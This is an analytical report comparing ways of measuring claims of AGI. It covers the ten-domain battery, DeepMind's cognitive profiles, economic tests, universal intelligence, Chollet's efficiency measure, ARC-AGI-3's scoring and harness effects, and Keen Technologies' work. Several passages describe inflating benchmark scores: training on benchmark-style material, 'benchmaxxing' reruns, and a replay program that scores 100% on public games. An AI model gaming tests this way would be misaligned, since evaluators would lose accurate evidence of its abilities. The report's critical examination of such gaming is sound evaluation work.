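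Fourati's stricter averages are meant to expose gaps like this one. He tested them on a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 whose memory storage score rises from 0 to 30% while its other scores stay the same. The ordinary average rises only 3 points, but the geometric mean jumps from 16 to about 55. That seems too generous for one modest improvement, and much of the jump comes from the value he substitutes for zero. He also applied the geometric mean within each domain, which lowered GPT-5's reasoning score from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if every sub-skill counts equally. The drop comes from adaptation, a sub-skill worth one point in the original battery, on which GPT-5 scored zero.

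A high enough pass mark on the ordinary total also limits how badly a system can do in any one domain. A model that scores above 95 has lost fewer than 5 points altogether, so it must have more than half marks in every domain. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Khoja, who helped write the battery, put the chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95 at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. He and Hiscott think most of the gaps need only ordinary engineering, and that only memory storage needs a breakthrough.

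The score also depends on the choice of domains. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from an influential statement of CHC theory. The battery leaves out smell, touch and several kinds of movement, which is reasonable for a test of the mind. It also splits long-term storage and retrieval, a single ability on that list, into two domains. If they shared one domain, GPT-5 would score 61 instead of 57. The split is defensible because later versions of the theory also separate them, but it doubles the weight of the area where current models are weakest.

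The well-educated adult used for comparison is closer to an ideal than to a real person. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 stands for someone highly proficient in every domain, but many graduates have forgotten their calculus and couldn't name a musical interval. A system that scored 85 might already be ahead of most graduates, though nobody can tell without giving graduates the same tasks.

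A system can also fail an item for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known test of reasoning, asks people to complete a pattern of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models in 2025 scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a description of the shapes instead of the picture, and with the description they beat most people. The models apparently had more trouble perceiving the shapes than reasoning about them. Psychologists check for this problem in people with an eye test, but someone testing a machine has to present each puzzle in more than one form.

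For a small team, this is the cheapest serious measure. The battery consists of task descriptions with examples, and anybody can grade a system by hand. Two careful people could probably do it in a week or two for little more than the price of access. But graders have discretion, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people will arrive at different totals. A founder could easily grade her own system too generously. Developers could also train on the public examples, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to reword questions or use similar new ones. Aguilera Briones notes that the definition also doesn't specify whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it at each step.

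A team that has built on a rented model also needs that model's score, so that it takes credit only for the difference. Up-to-date scores are hard to find. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website. The much-quoted score of 57 is for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, and a team would have to do its own grading of its base model.

### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

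Burnell and colleagues complain that existing benchmarks, including the ten-domain battery, don't cover the whole of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their framework, which they dated March 2026, is Google DeepMind's successor to the Levels grid, and three of the grid's authors also worked on it. It has ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception;
- generation, which covers speech, text and actions;
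- attention;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition, or knowing and managing one's own thinking;
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The team leaves out speed and wants examiners to measure it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Taking speed out of the ten-domain battery would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to 60.

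Under the protocol, an examiner first tests the system on many tasks for each of ten faculties, using private items that an independent third party has audited. The examiner then gives the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools, and calculates the percentage of them that the system beats on each faculty. These ten percentages make up the system's profile.

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. The Levels grid instead compares it with people skilled at each task. Most adults can't write software, so a system could beat the median of the new sample at coding and still be worse than nearly every working programmer. The new framework demands more breadth, however. A system must beat the median in all ten faculties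 to count as matching at least half of the sample, whereas the grid only requires a system to reach a given level on most tasks.

Few people would score at or above the human median in all ten abilities. If the abilities were independent, a randomly chosen adult would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. If they were perfectly correlated, half of all adults would. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair and normally distributed scores, one adult in eleven would. Someone who meets this standard is therefore rather unusual, even though the wording suggests an average person. A founder may fairly point this out if her system falls below the median in one ability, but it doesn't excuse a score near zero, which hardly any healthy adult has.

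A system whose true ability is exactly at the population median could also pass or fail by chance, because its measured percentile against a sample of 500 people would usually fall anywhere between about 46 and 54. Burnell and colleagues ask examiners to report this kind of uncertainty, along with how much a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question twice.

The framework is still a plan for a test. The paper's three profiles are of hypothetical systems, and there are few good tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. The paper also does not specify a profile that would count as AGI. Even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would need further scrutiny.

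A small team could not realistically run the protocol alone. Paying 500 people $20 an hour for ten hours of tests each would cost $100,000, and someone would still have to write the tasks and have them audited. But once another organisation had paid for the human scores, testing an additional system would cost only its running time and the examiner's fee. DeepMind is working with academics on the tests. If it ends up holding the private test items, small competitors would have reason to ask for an independent examiner.

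### Jobs and money

Economic measures assess work rather than mental abilities. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an *employment test*, which requires machines to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. He would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could perform acceptably. OpenAI's charter sets a higher standard, under which "highly autonomous systems" must outperform people at "most economically valuable work".

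Nilsson's measure and the charter's can give different results for the same system. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 60 do physical jobs for $30,000 a year and 40 do office jobs for $80,000. A system that masters all the office work can do 40% of the jobs, which account for 64% of the wages. That is less than half the work by Nilsson's count, but "most" of it by the charter's standard if economic value means wages. The charter doesn't specify whether it does, and it doesn't mention robots. Morris and colleagues infer from OpenAI's closure of its robotics research in 2021 that the company didn't mean to include physical work. They also think the charter's standard corresponds to Exceptional AGI, two levels above the one that fits most other definitions.

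To apply Nilsson's test, an examiner could fix a list of occupations, draw a random sample and have the system work in each for a few months, without replacing any workers, while ordinary employers judge whether the results are acceptable. To apply the charter's wording, the examiner would need to compare the system with the people who now do the work and record how often a person stepped in. The list must stay fixed in both cases because people move into new jobs as machines take over some of the old ones, so a system measured against whatever work people still do would never meet the standard.

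Labour statistics are poor evidence for either test. Employment in an occupation can fall because of a recession or because the work has moved abroad. It can also hold steady because capable machines are not yet licensed, so Morris and colleagues would judge a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Even if machines did replace workers in fifty occupations, that wouldn't establish generality, since fifty narrow programs could have done it. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about revenue, noting that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Good evidence would be one system, in one configuration, doing whole jobs in many unrelated occupations, for long enough that its mistakes have come to light and without people quietly correcting them.

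OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, no longer expects a clear moment of arrival. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes him as saying in 2024 that he and his interviewer would probably not agree "on the month or even the year". Such disagreement is reasonable to expect because the charter's definition gives no way of counting, which also makes a claim under that definition very hard to refute.

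A small team could afford trials in a handful of jobs, perhaps with its own customers, and good results would be worth publishing, but it couldn't sample a whole economy. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested an economic test that a start-up could afford, which is to give an AI $100,000 and see whether it can turn the money into $1 million within months. However, an AI could pass by luck. A fair bet that returns ten times the stake wins one time in ten, so if ten teams each staked everything on one such bet, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one of them passed.

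### Ten difficult tasks

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage drew up their ten tasks at the end of 2024 for a bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Put briefly, the AI should be able to:

- follow a new film and explain its characters and plot twists;
- do the same for a new novel;
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours;
- write short biographies and obituaries without making things up;
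- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- turn a plain-language description into more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code;
- convert published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check;
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar;
- make scientific discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize.

Four of these tasks come from an earlier list of five by Marcus. The fifth was cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Morris and colleagues said that failing some of Marcus's tasks might show that a system isn't AGI, but passing all five might not show that it is.

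The usual objection to the newer list is that several tasks are beyond ordinary people. The threshold of eight strengthens this objection, because only seven of the tasks don't involve a major prize. To pass, a system must do prize-winning work in at least one field. A typical adult could manage the film, the novel, the game and, with care, the obituary, for a score of four. Someone who was also a lawyer, a programmer and a mathematician would score seven, one short of passing.

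A founder whose system scores six can therefore claim, with some justification, that it has done better than most people. The list is more useful for assessing a system that passes eight tasks, because the tasks are so varied that such a system would be very hard to dismiss as narrow. It might still be unable to remember its users from one week to the next, which no task on the list requires.

For a small team, judging the results is a bigger obstacle than cost. Running a system on the first seven tasks takes a few weeks and some expert judges. Whether a 10,000-line program is free of bugs, or a screenplay deserves an Oscar, depends on those judges' opinion and patience. The Nobel task takes even longer to judge, because the scientific community often needs years to recognise that a discovery was important.

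### Whether abilities go together in machines

People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and summarize it statistically with the general factor, or *g*. The pattern allows a psychologist to test a few abilities in an hour and make a fair guess about the rest. If machines don't show the pattern, a high score in mathematics is weak evidence of other abilities. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* observes that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without consulting this psychological research.

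Ilić and Gignac (2024) examined 591 language models on 12 tests and found that the scores were correlated, which seemed to be early evidence for a machine version of *g*. But the correlation could arise because some models had far more training than others. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the same study as showing that models' capabilities closely track the computing power used to train them, and a model trained with more computing power would do better on all the tests. The 591 models are also not independent cases, since developers release many variants of the same few models.

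The pattern has since weakened. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports results from four benchmarks, using the first principal component, the single combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. For models from 2023 and 2024, it captured 92% of the variation, so one number was nearly enough to compare them. After the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, it captured 64%, and the second component's share rose from about 6% to about 36%. Comparing models now takes at least two numbers. Four benchmarks are a narrow base, but the result fits the idea that the old pattern came from developers scaling everything up together, and weakened when they began to train some skills harder than others.

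Even a perfect correlation between abilities wouldn't show that a system is balanced. Suppose three models score 20, 50 and 80 in mathematics and 2, 5 and 8 in memory. The scores are perfectly correlated, but even the best model can remember very little. Claiming that a model is AGI requires comparing it with people, and a correlation only compares models with one another.

This weakens part of the case for stricter averages. Fourati argues from the human evidence that abilities depend on one another, so that a person with poor working memory will also reason less well. But GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics despite scoring 4 out of 10 for working memory and zero for memory storage, so weak memory didn't prevent a full score. Stricter averages can still be right because plenty of work needs several abilities at once. A system without lasting memory can't take over a project that runs for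 months, even if it is very good at algebra.

This problem is worse for a small team with a new kind of system. What is known about how machine abilities correlate comes mainly from language models, and *When benchmark inferences do not compose* calls for separate evidence that test items and the relations between scores keep their meaning from one family of models to another. If a founder shows excellent results on three of ten abilities and asks people to infer the other seven, she is relying on a pattern that holds in humans and held for a while in language models. Nobody has checked whether it holds in her system, so she has to test all ten abilities.

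## Measures of how efficiently a system learns

Small teams seldom claim that their systems know more than the leading models. They usually claim that their systems learn better, as the compact machine Joscha Bach imagines would. Suppose such a machine learned arithmetic in an afternoon from ten worked examples but had not yet been taught any history or law. It would do badly on the ten-domain battery, which tests existing skills, even though it might be a major advance. A measure of learning efficiency could detect how well it learns. Such a measure could also expose a system that only looks like a fast learner because another company had already done most of its training.

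### Reward in every possible environment

In 2007 Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that they called universal intelligence. They wanted to capture an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they took the widest range they could, which is every environment that a computer could simulate. Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

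- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ(π) (upsilon) is its intelligence.
- μ is one environment, such as a maze or a card game, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. (Majumdar uses the same letter for a mix of tasks.)
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it on a chosen reference machine.
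- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

The agent is not told how each environment works, so it has to learn this from experience. An agent that learns slowly misses rewards in the meantime.

An environment with K = 3 has a weight of 1/8, and one with K = 10 has a weight of 1/1024. Suppose agent A earns 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one, while agent B earns 0.5 and 1.0. These two environments add about 0.113 to A's score and 0.063 to B's, so A is well ahead even though B has mastered the complex one. One environment with K = 3 weighs as much as 128 with K = 10, but complex environments still matter as a group because there are so many of them.

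Nobody can calculate the full score, because no general method can compute K. If an examiner has a 40-bit program that generates a particular maze, she knows that K is at most 40. To show that it is exactly 40, she has to rule out every shorter program. Some of those will still be running after a year, and there is no general method for determining whether a program will eventually produce the maze or run forever. She may find a shorter program and lower her estimate, but in general she can't confirm that she has found the shortest.

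The score also depends on the reference machine. A program for one machine can run on another with a translator, so changing machines alters each K by no more than a fixed number of bits. But a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. A founder could even design a machine on which the one-digit program "0" generates chess against a fixed opponent, while every other program has to begin with ten 1s. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together weigh at most 1/1024, given the theory's usual rule that no program may be the beginning of another. An agent that plays perfect chess and can do nothing else would score at least 0.5, while one that fails at chess but excels at everything else would score less than 0.001.

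The formula doesn't account for computing power either. The environment waits for the agent, so an agent that thinks for a century before each move can score as well as one that answers at once. A small team might claim to need less computing power, but that wouldn't raise its system's score.

Goldfeder and colleagues call the definition infeasible because no system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment. That would be a good objection if the definition set a minimum score, but the formula only assigns scores, including to weak agents. Their objection about testing is harder to answer, since they can quote Legg and Hutter's own admission that "various practical challenges" make it hard to turn the measure into an effective test.

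José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe tried to address some of these problems with their Anytime Universal Intelligence Test. According to AGI Society, the test generates interactive environments by a fixed procedure and works for agents of very different ability and speed. It is called "anytime" because the examiner can stop it at any point, though a longer test gives a better estimate. But someone still has to design the generating procedure, and the design affects the result much as the choice of reference machine does. AGI Society concludes that AGI has no generally accepted empirical test.

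### Skill, and what it took to acquire it

Suppose two programs each win 90% of their games at a new card game, one after 50 practice hands and the other after five million. They are equally skilled, but most people would call the first a better learner, unless its programmer had written the winning strategy into it beforehand.

François Chollet built his definition of intelligence on this intuition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks, taking three things into account. *Priors* are what the system knew or had built into it before it met the task. *Experience* is the practice it got on the task. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the test situations differ from the ones it practised on. In simplified form, each task contributes:

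generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

If the difficulty is 0.6, a program with priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2 scores 2. A program with the same priors but experience of 2.9 scores 0.2, a tenth as much for the same skill. Chollet's full version measures these quantities by the length of programs, so it has the same problem with K as Legg and Hutter's measure.

The definition is hard to apply when a team builds on another company's model. A founder may truthfully say that her product learned a customer's filing system from six examples, but the underlying model had already been trained on millions of documents about filing. Those documents belong in the denominator too, and she probably can't find out how many there were.

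Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks try to hold priors and experience constant instead of measuring them. Each of the original coloured-grid puzzles has a different rule, so a system can't simply memorise answers. The puzzles draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and the difference between inside and outside. If every test-taker starts with the same core knowledge and sees the same few examples, the raw score is a fair guide to learning efficiency.

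This worked for about five years. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the benchmarks, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the winner of the 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did poorly even as they grew, until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 on the original benchmark.

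Developers can defeat the design with enough practice material. They can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation believes that something like this happened with both benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence includes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the prompt gave the grids as plain numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI. In its reasoning, the model nevertheless called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours the benchmark assigns to those numbers. The model had evidently seen ARC-AGI material, which is widely available online, but the test doesn't show how much of its score came from that exposure. Under Chollet's definition the extra practice counts as experience, so the same score represents less intelligence, and an examiner can no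 longer tell from the score alone whether it reflects intelligence or practice.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which opened in March 2026, replaces puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and carry out a plan. Each game has a series of levels that build on one another. The foundation publishes 25 games as demonstrations and keeps 110 hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for its prize competition, which small teams also enter. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them.

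The examiner scores each level by dividing the human baseline by the number of actions the system takes and squaring the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 10 gets 100% and one that takes 20 gets 25%. To save money, the foundation stops a system at five times the human median, when it could earn only about 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

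Very different performances can therefore produce similar scores. A system that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. One that matches the human baseline on the first two of five levels, then gets stuck, scores 20%.

A system can also earn a small bonus for beating the baseline. The Decoder reported that a level could score no more than 100% at launch. The April revision of the paper raised the limit to 115%, though its printed formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%. According to *VISTA* (2026), the official scorer caps the squared score at 115%. Under that rule, a system that gets the full bonus on four levels can use nearly 20% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100% for the game.

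Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it, though six or more finished many of them. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that somebody solved each one. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it (the higher of the two middle values when their number is even). People who gave up don't affect this baseline, so it doesn't quite represent an average person. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low figure for people, but the estimate is plausible given how the scoring works. A system that scores 50% may already be doing better than a typical player.

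Before the launch, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expressed hope that this scoring would allow the first formal comparison of learning efficiency in people and machines. The scoring compares how much experience of a game each needs. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking isn't counted, and a model may write thousands of words between two actions. The scoring also doesn't count what the model learned before the test, so a developer could still improve the score by training on thousands of similar games. The foundation makes this harder by hiding most of the games and making them unlike one another, but it can't inspect a company's training data.

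People also see the games as coloured pictures, while models receive the grids as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines performance on the benchmark. The foundation disagrees, and points to a variant of one game in which Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% when researchers at Duke University gave it a specially built harness. Perception can't have been an insurmountable obstacle in that variant. In another game the same model scored zero with and without the harness, which fits either explanation.

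Those two results are also a warning to teams whose main product is a harness. The Duke researchers developed theirs on three public games, and it worked very well on some of the other games and not at all on the rest. Scores on public games can be even less informative. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people had made.

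### From half a percent to nearly 100

The leading models could hardly play at launch, when the best score was Claude Opus 4.6's 0.50%, according to the April 2026 revision. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by late July, and ARC Prize's results for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, gave 30.16%. GPT-6 Astra's two scores followed in September, 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness.

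The harnesses differ in what the model can remember from one move to the next. The Standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes the model writes in its visible replies. When OpenAI examined Sol's games, it found that the official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to reconstruct its plan after each move from whatever notes remained.

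The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between moves. When the history becomes too long, it uses *compaction*, which replaces older material with a summary. OpenAI had already tried both settings on Sol, whose score on the easier public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI ran this experiment itself and didn't report the effect of each setting separately. But both runs used the same model, so the difference is good evidence that the harness had been lowering Sol's score.

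ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort, with the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost, to nearest $1,000 | Adapter cost, to nearest $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
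| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the bottom row. Astra with the adapter and reasoning turned off beats Astra at maximum effort without the adapter by 34 points. With reasoning off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the adapter's benefit probably comes from a better record of the game. TNW also corrects a comparison it had published between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

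The table may also explain why OpenAI's reported score for Astra changed. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft announcement gave the score as 98.6% and the published version gave 99.9%. Two Stanford researchers attributed OpenAI's shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning tests with small changes to get a better score. The table lists both scores, the first at maximum effort and the second at high effort, so OpenAI may only have switched from one effort setting to the other. It did choose the best of the table's six rows, but with the adapter even the lowest score is above 96%.

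The choice of harness matters much more, and there is a reasonable case for both. ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness by deciding for itself what to write down, and a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies. But the human testers could use their own memories. The adapter gives the model something closer to that, and unlike the Duke harness it contains no strategies for the games. The adapter suits a claim about how well Astra can learn a new game in ordinary use, while 62.7% is the better number for comparing Astra with its predecessors and rivals.

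With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games. But the best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

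ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and says it warned when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that couldn't learn these games would fail that definition, but learning them shows only that a system can learn skills of this kind. The games are deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same result. Every level has a definite winning state, and nothing changes while the player thinks. A new employee has to cope with vague goals, changing circumstances and colleagues who don't wait. Most of the games also take people only a few minutes, so a model can win all of them and retain nothing the next day. The near-perfect score is therefore little evidence about long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero.

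OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A day later, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. That would be an improvement of 0.1 points if the score came from the adapter, or 37 points if it came from the Standard harness.

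### Measuring speed and dropping "general"

Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Chollet that learning matters more than a stock of skills, but they disagree with him about the word "general" and about using people as the yardstick. In February 2026 they proposed a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which is a system that can learn to outdo people at anything important. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. They argue that the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited, so nobody can finish testing them one at a time.

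Goldfeder and colleagues begin their case against "general" intelligence with humans. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but an ordinary computer program can beat him easily. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and seem good only compared with other humans. In their view, evolution made us quick to learn what mattered for survival, and we can't see our blind spots. They prefer excellent specialists to one generalist, because a system that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry will probably do worse at each task than a specialist.

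Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already objected that LeCun, in an earlier version of this argument, confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Hassabis argued that the brain is general in the sense that a computer is, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough time or memory, so a person can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

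Human abilities do cover only a sliver of all computable problems, but a system doesn't need unlimited time and memory to be called "general". In ordinary use the word describes breadth. A general hospital doesn't treat every illness, but it treats a wider range than an eye clinic. Carlsen's defeats show a limit on how well humans play chess, but they don't reduce the breadth of what the same brain can learn, which includes cooking and speaking Norwegian. On this reading, AGI means human breadth, and a team can meet or miss that standard however small the human range is.

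Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. That average gives equal weight to problems with no pattern. The theorem doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's formula, which gives simpler environments more weight. The real world is also full of patterns, and skills learned in one area often help in another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share a structure. Their case for specialists is better as a prediction about which products will win than as proof that a broad learner is impossible.

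Measuring speed of adaptation has an advantage for testing small teams' systems, because an examiner can invent a task and test a system on it the same day, which gives the developer little chance to prepare. But the examiner still has to choose the tasks, so the measure still has the problem of the endless list. Goldfeder and colleagues leave it to others to decide which tasks are useful enough to count.

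"Speed" is also ambiguous. Suppose one system masters a task after 100 examples and ten hours of computing, and another needs 10,000 examples but only ten minutes. The first is faster if examples are scarce, as with a rare disease, and the second is faster if they are plentiful. Speed also depends on the target accuracy. If one system reaches 60% accuracy after ten examples but never exceeds 65%, while another needs a thousand examples to reach 95%, the first gets to 60% sooner but never gets to 90%. A founder who says that her system learns ten times faster has to specify what she is counting and how well the system performed when she stopped measuring.

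## How likely a small team is to get there first

A small team whose system really did learn ten times faster would have a great advantage, but larger rivals could still reach AGI first by spending more or copying the idea. The team's chances depend on what today's systems lack. Six people might find a missing insight before six thousand do, but if the systems lack computing power, a larger rival will almost certainly reach AGI first.

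### Carmack's bet

The programmer John Carmack is probably the best-known recent advocate of the small team. He co-founded id Software, which made the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, and later became chief technology officer of the virtual-reality company Oculus. In August 2022 his AGI start-up, Keen Technologies, raised $20 million. According to Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack's New Holy Grail*, he could have funded the company himself but thought that other people's money would make him more disciplined.

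Carmack's argument begins with the length of the program. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, an interview from early 2023, he predicted that AGI would take "a few tens of thousands of lines of code". One person writing 50 lines a day could produce 30,000 in 600 days, whereas the Chrome browser has 20 to 30 million lines, more than anyone could type in a lifetime. He expected a short program because a person's entire DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, and he put the brain's share at about 40 megabytes. He also pointed out that the core code of systems such as GPT-3 and AlphaFold is only thousands of lines long, not counting the general-purpose software it runs on.

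These are good reasons to think the program is short, but they don't show that it is easy to find or that it takes little compute to run. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human genome, and Carmack himself described both the brain and current AI as a simple program used on a massive scale.

He thought that about half a dozen insights were still missing and that the big laboratories might overlook them. The laboratories all recruit from the same pool of researchers, he said, and can reproduce one another's products within a couple of months. He wanted to be a "random test point" somewhere else. His first goal was a system like a toddler, which can't multiply but can learn. Engineers and psychologists could then study and teach it.

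Carmack's best-known estimate is a 60% chance that someone, not necessarily Keen, will show "clear signs of life" of AGI in 2030. He gave that figure in the interview, up from 50% a few years earlier, and put the chance at 95% by 2050. By signs of life he meant a being on a computer that most people would recognise as intelligent, conscious and roughly on our level, whether or not it had much economic effect. The profile of him gives a 60% chance that "the effort" will have initial success by 2030, so people easily mistake the number for his estimate of Keen's chances.

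He was far more modest about his own chances, which he put at "a couple percent", about a thirtieth of the famous figure. He said that it would be "incredibly hubristic" to be confident of beating OpenAI, DeepMind and the Chinese laboratories. He told his investors only that he had a non-negligible chance of working out some of the important pieces, which is not a claim that AGI is imminent. Keen came closer to such a claim when it partnered with the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack’s Keen Technologies Partners To Speed Development of Artificial General Intelligence* describes a prototype that shows "AGI signs of life" by 2030 as the partnership's goal, not as a prediction.

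The bet could still be sensible. A 2% chance of something worth $1 trillion has an expected value of $20 billion, a thousand times what Keen raised. Investors who owned the whole company would break even on average if its chance of success were only 1 in 50,000. The $20 million is therefore hardly any evidence that Keen will succeed, even though its investors include the founders of Stripe and Shopify.

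### What Keen has shown since

Carmack said in an interview that he wanted to spend several years building small things before paying for large experiments. Sutton suited that plan. He shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Amii, the Canadian research institute where Sutton is an adviser, quotes Carmack's complaint that AI, despite having plenty of money, computing power and data, is "still dominated by fashions".

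In a 2025 talk at the institute's conference, Carmack described a robot that plays Atari video games through a camera and a mechanical joystick (Amii, *Keen Technologies Research Directions*, 2025). The slides, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, name six researchers. A page headed "Missteps" lists starting at too low a level and avoiding larger experiments for too long. The team was training the robot on a single laptop graphics card.

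The slides also describe problems that nobody has solved. A system that learns several games one after another tends to forget the earlier ones. In one large earlier project, learning a game from scratch also worked better than adapting a system that already knew others. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to reach generality this way, because a general learner should get better at learning with experience, and after years of playing should approach a new game better than a beginner does.

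*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes the finished robot, which costs less than $1,000 to build. Most research programs play games that wait for them to move, but this robot plays in real time, with a delay of about 165 milliseconds between seeing something and moving the stick, close to human reaction time. The team let it practise each of six games for five and a half hours and repeated each experiment at least four times. It improved at every game, and nobody had to step in over nearly 145 hours.

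The team then moved the trained programs to a second robot of identical design, where they did worse on all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but just missed the ball. When the researchers let the program keep learning on the second robot in two of the games, its play improved. This supports Keen's view that a system has to keep learning after deployment.

The program is weak evidence of progress towards AGI because it combined existing techniques and learned each game separately. Javed and colleagues reported its average reward but didn't compare it with a human player's, although human-level play was feasible according to the slides. They succeeded in their aim of building a reliable platform for experiments, but the platform is a long way from the toddler-level intelligence Carmack described.

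In July 2026, a month after the paper, Sutton and its lead author, Khurram Javed, left Keen to found Oak Lab. The lab aims to build an agent that never stops learning and runs on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). Sutton thinks current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient". In June, he argued that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate its own output, and so cannot make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

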